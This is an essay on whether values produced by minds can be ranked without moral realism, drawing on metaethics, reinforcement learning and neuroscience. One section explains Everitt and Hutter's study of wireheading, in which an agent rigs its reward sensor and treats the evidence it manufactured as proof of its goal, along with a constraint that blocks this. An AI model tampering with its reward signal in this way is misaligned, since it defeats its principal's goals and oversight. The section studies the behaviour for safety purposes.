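# Values as products of cognition without moral realism, and whether they can be ranked

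## Realism, non-realism and what it means for a value to be better

A value is something that a person or other agent cares about for its own sake. Someone who values her friends' welfare wants them to do well even if she gains nothing and never hears of it. Values differ from passing urges, such as a craving for a cigarette that the smoker would be glad to lose. They also differ from reward, the signal in a brain or learning system that reinforces whatever led to it. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that minds produce values and that nothing outside minds makes those values right or wrong. If they are correct, it is not obvious what it means to call one person's values better than another's.

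That question belongs to metaethics. Ethics asks what is good, such as whether a lie is ever permissible or how much an animal's pain counts. Metaethics asks what such claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Sayre-McCord (2007), in *Metaethics*, describes the field as an attempt to understand the metaphysical, epistemological, semantic and psychological presuppositions of moral thought. That includes what a moral fact would be, how anyone could know one, what moral words mean and how moral judgement leads people to act. Two people can agree in ethics but disagree in metaethics. For example, both may be certain that cruelty is wrong, while one takes this for a fact about the universe and the other for an expression of how she feels.

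One case illustrates most of the disagreements. A man hurts animals because he enjoys their suffering. He has no false beliefs about what he is doing, and he isn't motivated by money or fear. His society condemns cruelty to animals, and his neighbours would call his values worse than theirs if they knew. Would they be right, and what would make them right? The case leaves open what else the man cares about, because some ways of ranking values depend on that.

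Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Sharon Street, a critic of realism, defines it more broadly in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), as the view that at least some truths about value of any kind hold whatever evaluative attitudes people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond as an example. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everybody could be mistaken about that. But its being worth $1,000 depends on people, and if they all thought it was worth more, it would be. Moral realists think the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's being made of carbon, in that it doesn't depend on what people think.

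The independence that realists claim for moral truth is limited. A realist can agree that hurting a cat is wrong because of what the cat feels, which is a fact about a mind. She denies only that the wrongness depends on what anyone thinks or feels about hurting cats. She can also accept that brains produce values, since brains also produce beliefs about planets, and planets exist independently of those beliefs. Non-realism therefore requires a further claim that neuroscience alone cannot establish, namely that there is no attitude-independent moral truth for values to match.

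Philosophers have rejected moral realism in several ways. Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts, so nothing is right or wrong. Expressivists hold that a value judgement expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing a fact. Relativists hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to the standards of some person or group. Constructivists hold that what is valuable is whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things, or from a suitable procedure of reasoning.

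A relativist can also be a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is true of someone who believes that different duties bind different castes and that the universe just is that way. Relativism counts as non-realist only when the standards themselves depend on what people accept.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), asked his readers to look for the vice in a wilful murder. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice until they look at their own reaction and find a sentiment of disapproval. The vice, he wrote, "lies in yourself, not in the object." He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the natural philosophy of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects. He expected the discovery to have little or no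 influence on practice because, he thought, nothing concerns people more than their own pleasure and uneasiness.

The next paragraph of the *Treatise* is the source of what philosophers now call the is-ought gap. Hume complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case, then begin without notice to write about what ought to be. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that none of these writers had explained how claims about what ought to be could follow from claims about what is.

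It does not follow from the fact that the man's act causes an animal agony that he ought not to do it. The argument becomes valid with an extra premise, such as that nobody ought to cause agony for fun, but this premise already contains an "ought". More facts about nerve fibres, the man's childhood or what most people feel would not supply that premise. A premise that uses "ought" only to predict would not help either. An essay in Boston Review gives the example of a stone dropped from a window, where "It ought to land in three seconds" means that it probably will, and there is no blame if it lands late.

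The is-ought gap does not refute realism, because a realist can hold that some ought-claims are true without being derived from anything else. The gap is just as much a problem for non-realists. The fact that someone's brain values kindness doesn't establish whether kindness is better than cruelty, so a non-realist who wants to rank values has to supply a standard and say whose it is.

### Explaining a value and justifying it

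Explaining why someone holds a value is different from justifying the value. *Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) uses this difference to argue against the evidence for moral facts, with a case similar to that of the cruel man. You round a corner, see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and judge without any reasoning that this is wrong. Harman compares this to a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton."

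To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton caused the trail and that light from the trail reached his eye. If his training and expectations could explain the thought equally well on their own, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. Explaining your thought about the cat requires the children, the cat, the fire and your moral sensibility, but it does not seem to require that the act was in fact wrong. Even if the children burn the cat "because it is wrong", their belief that it is wrong is what moves them. Harman also asked whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody perceives numbers either. But he pointed out that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, while nobody seems to need moral principles for that.

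Nicholas Sturgeon, a realist, disputed the claim that you would have judged the act wrong whether or not it was. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), give his reply. The act is wrong because it is gratuitous cruelty. If it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty (the children might have been petting the cat), and you would not have thought it wrong. So the judgement does vary with the wrongness. But an expressivist who disapproves of cruelty can assert all of this, including that petting the cat would not have been wrong. The reply weakens Harman's argument, but it does not show that wrongness is anything more than cruelty together with an attitude towards it.

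Whoever wins that exchange, knowing what caused a value does not settle whether to keep it. A complete account of the man's genes, upbringing and brain chemistry would neither excuse nor condemn his cruelty, and a similar account of his neighbours would not discredit their compassion. To discredit a value by its origins, a critic needs a further claim, for example that the value is supposed to track some truth and that the process that produced it had no tendency to do so. The evolutionary argument against realism has this form.

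Harman also distinguished two forms of nihilism that people confuse. An extreme nihilist gives up morality as an atheist gives up religion. A moderate nihilist thinks that moral judgements express feelings or commands rather than describe the world, so she can deny that there are moral facts and still call the burning of the cat wrong.

### Four senses of "better"

Calling one value better than another requires a scale on which to compare them. The neighbours who call their values better than the man's could have any of four scales in mind.

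They may mean **better by the speaker's standard**: their values score higher on the values of whoever is speaking. A neighbour who cares about animals ranks her own values above the man's because people who share hers cause less suffering. This is true and costs her nothing to establish, but he can do the same in return, since by his standard her squeamishness spoils good sport. It works the same way across time. If the man reforms and looks back on progress, then on a relativist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the most he can claim is progress from his present point of view. His earlier self would have seen a decline. (Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a version of this sense in which the standard stays fixed even if the speaker's values later change.)

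They may mean **better by the holder's standard**, in the sense that the man would satisfy his own values better if he gave up this one. Suppose he has a daughter who is frightened by what he does, and he wants her trust more than anything else. His taste for cruelty then keeps him from something he cares about more, and a neighbour can tell him so in terms he already accepts. This criticism would not apply if he had no daughter and cared about nothing else that his cruelty put at risk.

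**Better by a shared standard** means better by a standard that every agent with values is committed to, whatever else the agent values. A modest candidate is the requirement to take some means to one's ends, which comes with having ends at all. The man meets this requirement because he acts effectively on his desire to hurt animals. Kantian constructivists think much more follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that reasons to be moral come from our nature as rational agents, not from our interests or desires, and so bind every rational being. If that is right, and if those reasons rule out cruelty to animals, they apply to the man even without a daughter. Humean constructivists, who base value on each agent's own attitudes, doubt that valuing alone commits anyone to so much.

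Finally, the neighbours may mean **better independently of any valuer**. In this sense, cruelty would be worse than kindness even if everyone enjoyed cruelty and no one had ever minded it. Ordinary moral experience can feel like this. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, remarks that a person who cringes at a cruel act does not then think that it may not be wrong for the person who did it.

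Non-realists have to give up only this last sense of "better", which requires value independent of any valuer. Even an error theorist can say that one set of values does better than another by a stated standard, as long as she does not claim that the standard is a moral fact. The dispute is over how much the other three senses provide.

Any standard will produce a ranking, so a ranking alone establishes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a stolen newspaper. An ideally informed and impartial observer might disapprove of the theft, while a crowd of drunken Vikings would cheer it. Both are facts about how an imaginary judge would respond, and calling one of them "moral wrongness" gives the thief no reason to care about it. One remedy is to make the judge an improved version of the thief himself. But different people's improved versions may differ, in which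 case the same theft can be wrong relative to one person and right relative to another.

We can therefore ask of any ranking whether it counts the cruel man's cruelty as wrong and whether it gives him a reason to care. His cruelty is wrong by his neighbours' standard, but that gives him no reason to care. His own standard would give him a reason, but his cruelty may not be wrong by that standard. A shared standard could do both, if there is one.

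### Who counts as a realist

Authors disagree about the labels. According to the philosopher Crispin Wright, announcing that one is a realist about ethics tells most philosophical audiences very little. Much of the confusion comes from the word "objective", which Kantymir separates into two senses. In the first, a claim is objective if its truth depends on facts that exist apart from human perception, such as the squareness of a box but not the funniness of a joke. In the second, a claim is objective if someone reached it by a sound method, free of bias and special pleading. Constructivists and some expressivists claim the second kind of objectivity while denying that moral facts are anything like squareness.

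Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, from 1952, identifies moral properties with the tendency of actions to draw certain responses from an observer who is omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. This makes morality depend on the attitudes of a mind, but Firth called the theory objectivist because the facts about how such an observer *would* respond hold even if no such observer exists.

Van Norden, in *Anthropocentric Realism about Values*, goes further and calls his view a form of realism. He compares values to poisons. Nothing is poisonous from the perspective of pure physics, and breathing pure carbon dioxide is poisonous for humans but not for plants. Still, whether a substance is poisonous for humans does not depend on what any person or culture believes. Similarly, he argues, values make sense only because humans exist, with their particular needs and limits, but given those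 needs there are facts about value that whole cultures can miss. He finds the same view in the ancient Confucian thinker Xunzi, who taught that Heaven is indifferent to human conduct and that sage-kings invented ritual and standards of righteousness to keep people out of chaos.

Whether this is realism by Street's definition depends on whether a need is an evaluative attitude, which is debatable. A more useful question is which sense of "better" the view would support. Van Norden's standard applies to all humans, including the cruel man, whatever they endorse, but not to an agent with different needs. The comparison with poison does not establish whether the man's cruelty is bad for creatures like him in the way that carbon dioxide is.

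## How brains compute values

The cruel man's brain presumably works much like his neighbours', yet he enjoys what horrifies them. The leading account of how similar brains come to differ like this comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use these methods to train machines, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model animals and people. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) calls reinforcement learning the most plausible current model of the cognition behind motivated behaviour, though she doubts that we could label any single part of it "the values".

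### Learning from prediction errors

Reward is a signal that arrives at a particular moment, such as the brain's response to a mouthful of sugar. An agent uses rewards to learn a value for each situation, which is a forecast of the total reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It then chooses by comparing forecasts. One simple rule is to take the action with the highest learned value most of the time and a random action otherwise, so that the agent keeps learning about alternatives.

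Learned values are different from values in the sense of things an agent cares about for their own sake. A rat may expect a lot of reward from a corridor but care about it only because it leads to food.

The agent improves its forecasts by comparing them with what happens. When it moves from a situation s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

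V(s) is the learned value of the situation it has left, V(s′) is the learned value of the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The error is positive if things turned out better than the forecast and negative if they turned out worse. The agent then corrects the old forecast by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a chamber contains food worth a reward of 10, nothing follows the food, the rat starts with no expectations, and α is 0.5. On the first visit the error is 10, and the chamber's value rises from 0 to 5. On the second visit the error is 5, because the rat expected 5, and the value rises to 7.5. On the third visit the value rises to 8.75. If the food then disappears, the next error is −8.75, and the value falls by half.

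Value also spreads backwards to whatever comes before the reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rat reaches the chamber through an empty corridor. On the first run the corridor gains no value, because the chamber has none yet. On the second run the chamber is worth 5, so the error on leaving the corridor is 4.5, and the corridor's value rises to 2.25 although the rat has never eaten there.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that midbrain dopamine neurons signal something very like δ. In monkeys, these neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue regularly preceded the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

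### Stored values and moral judgement

An agent can use rewards in two ways. A model-free learner stores a number for each action in each situation and adjusts it by the rule above, without recording why the action led to reward. A model-based planner predicts the outcome of each action and computes the action's value from that prediction. If a rat learns elsewhere that the food in the chamber now makes it sick, a rat that plans will stop going there at once, while a rat that relies on stored values will keep going until several bad visits have lowered the stored number. Planning adapts faster than stored values do but takes more computation.

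In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), Fiery Cushman used this distinction to explain why most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five live in both cases. A planner that looks at outcomes would approve of both. But in ordinary life, pushing people leads to tears, anger and punishment, so the action itself acquires a bad stored value. Flipping a switch has no such history. People therefore condemn the push even when they agree that its results are better.

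In *Models of Morality* (2013), Molly Crockett added a third system, the Pavlovian system, which produces reflexes of approach and withdrawal. She suggested that it makes people stop thinking along any branch of a plan once they reach a serious harm. If the harm is the means of rescue, they would stop before reaching the rescue, which lies further along the same branch. They could still reach a rescue that causes harm only as a side effect, because the branch leading to it does not pass through the harm.

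In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman and colleagues had already looked for an aversion to actions apart from their results. They explained to volunteers that nobody would be hurt, then asked them to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted, a sign of an aversive reaction, more when they performed the attacks than when they watched someone else do so or made harmless movements that took the same effort.

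The volunteers knew that the outcome was harmless, so a system that evaluates actions only by their predicted outcomes would not have produced an aversion. The experiment does not show whether they had learned the aversion, as Cushman's account holds, or were born with it. Constriction of blood vessels is not itself a moral judgement, although the same paper found that people who reacted more strongly in this way were less willing to endorse harm in dilemmas.

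The learning account could explain the cruel man's values as easily as his neighbours'. If he hurt animals as a boy and his friends laughed and nobody punished him, the value his brain stored for hurting animals would have gone up.

### A learned disgust that reversed at once

If motivation depended only on past experience, a cue that had always preceded something unpleasant would stay unattractive until new experience changed that. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against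 the far wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that made them salt-deficient, a state none of them had experienced before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They took no new interest in the lever that signaled nothing, so the drugs had not simply made all levers attractive. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

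The update rule cannot produce this result by itself. The rats had never had a good experience of the salt, so no positive error could have raised the lever's value before they approached it. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). The formula adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ stands for the current state of the brain and body. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned reward is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the sum is about +1, and the rat approaches the lever.

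Ordinary model-based planning does not fit well either. In earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats often failed to choose actions that would earn them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. They seemed to plan from a memory of how bad the salt had been. Robinson and Berridge propose that a cue such as the lever instead brings back the taste of salt, which the brain then evaluates afresh.

Twelve animals is a small sample, but essentially all of them behaved this way. A bigger worry is that salt may be a special case. The researchers behind *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) knew of no other food that switches between punishment and reward in this way. They found that activity in rats' dopamine neurons fell below baseline when a normal rat tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar. This confirms that bodily need can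 reverse the response to a taste, though it does not test whether the change comes before any tasting. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a model that accounts for the reversal by giving a standard learning agent a drive, a measure of how far its body is from a healthy balance.

The new attraction to the lever was also closer to an urge than to a value. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull of a cue, and both from learning. The experiment is good evidence that motivation is more than a record of past rewards, but it involved a craving for salt, which is very different from a value such as caring about a friend.

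### Value signals in the human brain

To choose between an apple and a concert ticket, a brain needs some way to compare them. Many neuroscientists think it puts every option on one scale of "subjective value". Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 brain-imaging papers, with 3,857 participants, to find where in the brain such a scale might be. They counted one outcome as having more subjective value than another if participants preferred it. The outcomes included money, juice, music and attractive faces, but not physical pain or drugs.

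A brain region that responds more to a large prize than to a small one may be tracking value, or it may only be tracking importance, since large prizes grab attention, as large losses do. Experiments that offer only rewards cannot separate these possibilities. If penalties are included, activity that tracks value should rise steadily from large losses to large gains, while activity that tracks importance should be high at both ends and low in the middle.

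The anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, showed the second pattern. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, mostly showed the first. Of 200 papers that reported more activity for better outcomes somewhere in the brain, 112 reported it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of 77 that reported more activity for worse outcomes, only 12 reported it there. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responded both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and to money as well as to things like juice.

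Bartra and colleagues measured how often studies reported effects at each brain location, not how large those effects were. The striatum as a whole also showed signs of both patterns. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* (2017) reports a later experiment with 18 people that found the same split. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with value but not detectably with importance, while activity in the ventral striatum varied with both.

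Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) were concerned that earlier reviews had mixed too many kinds of task, so in *Economic value in the Brain* they reviewed only studies of auctions in which people do best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to them. The sample was 24 studies with 731 participants, according to a conference abstract of the paper. Higher bids were associated with more activity in the ventral striatum and in more lateral parts of the prefrontal cortex.

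These studies mostly concern things that people want to have. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015) grew out of an interest in public goods such as a healthy environment. Activity in the familiar regions followed people's preferences across four categories of goods combined, and still did when the researchers left out any one category. But this pooled result could hold even if one category contributed nothing, so it is weak evidence that the brain values a river one will never visit on the same scale as a snack.

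### Learning whose interests count

A child who has stored only the results of her own actions would have little basis for judging a dispute between strangers. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how she might acquire a more general ability. In the model, each person gives a certain weight to every other person's welfare, and the child infers these weights from what people do.

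She does this by Bayesian inference, shifting her confidence towards whichever hypothesis makes the observed behaviour more likely. Suppose she starts with 50% confidence that her mother cares about strangers as much as family, and 50% that her mother hardly cares about strangers at all. A mother of the first kind would share a scarce meal with a stranger 80% of the time, and one of the second kind 20%. If the child sees her mother share once, her confidence in the first hypothesis rises to 80%, and if she sees it twice, to about 94%. The full model also includes principles behind the weights, such as "family first" or "everyone equally", so a few observations can guide her verdicts about people she has never met.

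The child still has to settle her own weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that she moves towards the values of people she cares about and adjusts her principles to fit her own attachments and feelings. In their simulations, these assumptions were enough for a learner to generalise from sparse and noisy evidence, and for a society's values to change a great deal within a few generations. The simulations show that such a process could work, but not that children use it. Through the same inference, a child who grew up among people like the cruel man would learn to give animals no weight.

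### Which part of the machinery is the value?

A person can value something without being rewarded by it. A woman who values her friends' welfare, for example, wants them to do well even if she never hears of it, in which case she gets no reward. This counts against the simplest account, that to value something is to experience reward in its presence or when it does well. Equating valuing with learned values works no better, because learned values mix means with ends. As Aronowitz points out, ordering an ice cream has a high expected value, although the reward comes only from eating it.

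Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), started from a different difficulty, which is that nobody awards points to an animal in a forest the way a game designer awards them to a player. They suggested that the animal's brain represents its current internal state and the states it aims for, along several dimensions such as food and warmth, and values whatever brings the two closer together. This fits the salt-deprived rats, which valued the same taste more because they were further from the state their bodies needed. On this account, goals rather than rewards are the natural place to look for values. It doesn't explain how someone acquires a goal such as keeping promises, which has no obvious counterpart in the body's needs.

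Aronowitz thinks all such accounts miss something. Her example is Masha, who grew up observing Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters, and she feels no guilt about it. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask "spicy or mild?". The question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life, because that value remains in how she divides up her options.

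People divide up the world for reasons that have little to do with their current rewards, so the division does not only reflect values located elsewhere. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers tended to press when a moving figure changed direction and the German speakers did not, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. For some artificial agents, the division does only reflect values located elsewhere. An engineer who builds a robot to get through hedge mazes first decides what to reward and then picks the simplest map that serves the purpose, so the rewards explain the map.

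This shows that Masha's way of dividing options can influence her choices independently of what she now finds rewarding. It is less clear that this influence amounts to caring, since a sceptic could say that she has lost the value and kept a habit of sorting food. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether people's past values persist in this way. She infers that they do from findings about how slowly memories update. If Aronowitz is right, Masha is ambivalent, and could become consistent either by dropping the old question or by caring about the answer again.

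### Predicting verdicts without grading them

We need a further standard to call a value good, whichever part of the machinery we identify as the value. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make this point about artificial agents in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. A reward function assigns rewards to actions in situations. If it represents the agent's self-interest, an action is right for the agent when it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward. They argue that we need a separate reward function that represents morality to call the action *morally* right.

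Knoks and Slavkovik's discussion of an example called "Cake or Death" shows how much depends on that function. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. If baking is ethical, baking earns 1, and if killing is ethical, killing earns 3. The agent can also ask a companion first. If both possibilities are equally likely, the wrong choice earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then always baking earns 0.5 on average, always killing earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2. The agent therefore asks, and kills if the companion says killing is ethical. The example's designers called this policy sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that killing three people would then be the morally best action by the designers' own standard.

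Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, cite a theorem that some policy is optimal whenever situations and actions are finite in number and rewards are bounded, and another that an agent can learn the values of its actions by trial and error. If human life fits these assumptions, they say, an "objective ethic" exists and people can discover it. But the theorems hold for any bounded reward function. If the cruel man's brain rewards the suffering of animals, there is an optimal policy for him too, and he can learn it in the same way. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho accept that different reward functions would yield different ethics, and suggest maximising the survival of humanity. That may be a good choice, but no theorem about learning supports it, and it introduces an "ought" of the kind that Hume asked writers to account for.

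The same is true of the other models. Cushman's model explains why people condemn the push from the footbridge, and it would work equally well if they were mistaken. Harman's argument about the burning cat would lead us to expect this, since the explanation doesn't refer to an act's being wrong. A realist can answer that a good model of how children learn to add would predict their mistakes as well as their correct answers, and nobody would infer that sums have no correct answers. But a teacher can use arithmetic to check a sum, whereas realists and non-realists disagree about what the neighbours are relying on when they call the man's cruelty wrong.

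## How a mind learns what it values

People correct their own values as well as other people's, but it isn't obvious what they check them against. A student who has wanted for years to be a surgeon starts operating, finds that it doesn't excite her, and says, "I thought I wanted this, but I was wrong." She seems to have discovered something. Her statement can be literally true as long as her earlier belief was wrong about some fact about *her*. It doesn't require independent facts about which lives are worth wanting, which a realist might point to.

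John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, propose an account of that fact in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They distinguish learning from learning *about* something. A rat whose stored values rise and fall with its rewards has learned, but it need not have beliefs about what it values, whereas the student has revised such a belief. People do this often, for example when they decide that a goal they pursued for years was "more a social script than my own values". Wentworth and Lorell take this way of talking as strong evidence that something in our heads works like beliefs about values. It is suggestive at most, because common ways of talking can misdescribe what is happening, as when people say that the sun rises.

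If people have beliefs about their values, they need evidence for those beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward. On their view, the brain uses reward to update its beliefs about what it values, much as it uses sights and sounds to update its beliefs about the world. The student believed she loved surgery, so she expected operating to feel rewarding. When it didn't, she revised her belief.

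The title of their essay overstates what this shows. The student has learned a fact about herself, that she does not value surgery. Given Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", it doesn't follow that she ought to give surgery up, or that her values are good. Wentworth himself distinguishes a person's values from goodness.

### The ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the proposal with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys the taste, and concludes that she values it. Someone then tells her that she is eating ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so her estimate rises again, although she feels no new reward. Later she reflects that putting any insect in her mouth would disgust her, and she partly reverses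 the earlier reduction.

Bayes' rule shows why that last step is reasonable. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the diner is 60% confident that she values the dish before she learns what it is. She thinks that she would feel disgust with probability 0.1 if she valued it and 0.7 if she did not. After the disgust, her confidence should be:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.34 ≈ 0.18

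Now suppose she knows that she has a hard-wired aversion to eating insects. Disgust is then likely whether or not she values the dish, say with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.9 if she doesn't:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.84 ≈ 0.57

The same disgust that cut her confidence by more than two thirds now barely changes it. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Lorell compares it to finding a wet pavement and then learning that the sprinklers were on last night, so the wet pavement is no longer much evidence of rain.

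### Inferring a goal from rewards

Wentworth and Lorell credit an idealised version of their model to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Everitt and Hutter wanted to stop artificial agents from "wireheading", or tampering with their own reward signal. A moderately clever chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will try to win, but a clever enough one will rewire its sensor to always report 1.

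Their remedy starts by treating the reward as evidence about the agent's goal. The agent tries to satisfy a utility function, which gives every state of the world a score, but it does not know which function is the true one. A principal, such as a chess referee, applies the true function and sends the score as a reward. The agent begins with a probability C(u) for each candidate function u. When it receives reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that would have given s a different score and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

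Learning about the goal in this way does not stop wireheading by itself, as Everitt and Hutter show with a small example. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and there are two candidate functions:

| | Neutral position | Loss | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Losing is good (false) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the false function, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and scores this plan at 1. Playing for the neutral position would score 0, so the agent prefers to lose, relying on evidence it manufactured that the referee wanted it to lose.

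Everitt and Hutter block this with a constraint. The agent can predict a reward from its model of how the world and its sensors work, or from its beliefs about the utility function, and it may take an action only if the two predictions agree. If it rigs the sensor, its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the plan. If it loses without rigging the sensor, the expected score is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a rigged sensor, whereas under most settings the constrained agent could choose only unrigged ones.

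Everitt and Hutter proved their result only for an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they left open how to build the two sets of beliefs so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Still, the result corrects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that explicit beliefs about our values allow us to avoid wireheading, since the agent in the example has such beliefs and wireheads anyway. A person who refuses heroin also needs something like the constraint. She can predict that the drug would feel wonderful whatever she valued, so the feeling would be no evidence of what she values.

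The agent also has a referee, whose utility function exists whether or not the agent works it out. A human brain has no referee, so it is unclear what could make the diner's beliefs about her values true.

### Real as a fictional character is real

Wentworth and Lorell answer this in a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They ask us to imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object called a "squirgle". No squirgle exists off the screen, but viewers can recognise it from moment to moment, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. Harry Potter doesn't exist either, but readers can be wrong about him, and someone who has read the early books can make good guesses about the later ones.

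They claim that values are real in the same sense, and that reward signals play the role of the screen. A person's values exist exactly to the extent that her rewards "can be compactly represented as generated by some consistent valuation". They treat what she says she prefers, what her choices reveal, and how much pleasure she feels as at best proxies for her values.

To see what compactness means, suppose a person's diary records 1,000 rewards, each either good or bad. If they follow no pattern, writing them down takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no digits. Now suppose that one valuation, such as "enjoys company and hates being watched", predicts 95% of the entries. An efficient code needs only about 286 bits to identify the exceptions. If stating the valuation takes another 50 bits, the total is still about a third of the original length. If no valuation shortens the record, by this criterion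 the person has no values for her beliefs to be about. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and say that a sceptic about values would then be entirely correct.

The criterion helps with the woman who values her friends' welfare even if she never hears of it. She gets no reward from a friend's secret success, but the valuation that best predicts the rewards she does get may be about her friends. A rival valuation, on which she cares only about hearing good news, predicts most of the same rewards. She can test the two by imagining a machine that feeds her false reports of her friends' happiness. If the thought repels her, that reaction is also a reward signal, and only the valuation about her friends predicts it. Everitt and Hutter make a related comparison with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions. An agent that maximises reward would enter it, while one that maximises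 the utility of the world's actual state would not.

The fictional-character account also explains, without assuming moral realism, how the student can be wrong about her values. They are a pattern in her brain's rewards, so they depend on her mind, but her opinion of them does not determine what they are, just as a reader's opinion does not determine what Harry Potter is like.

### Changed values and corrupted signals

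Wentworth and Lorell distinguish changes in a person's values from changes in her beliefs about them. The same distinction applies to the squirgle on the screen. If it turns into a different squirgle, the object has changed, but if a viewer notices a feathery patch that earlier frames also show, only her beliefs have changed. Ageing and pregnancy can alter a person's rewards for years, so two valuations, one earlier and one later, describe those rewards better than one does. By contrast, a man who thinks he wants power by any means may find, when the chance comes, that he is squeamish about trampling on people. If he would have been just as squeamish all along, he has learned what his values are without changing them.

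In the diary example, suppose the pattern of rewards changes halfway through. A single valuation would predict the first half well and the second half no better than chance, and describing the record with it would take about 700 bits. Describing the record with two valuations and the date of the change would take only about 400 bits, so it would be correct to say that the person's values changed.

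A commenter on the essay discussed the salt-deprived rats, which were at first repelled by a salty taste and later attracted to it. He thought it more insightful to say that they had always valued a healthy bodily balance than that they had come to value salt. The authors replied that this depends on which description compresses the rewards better. If "keep the body in balance" predicts both the repulsion and the attraction, the rats' values never changed.

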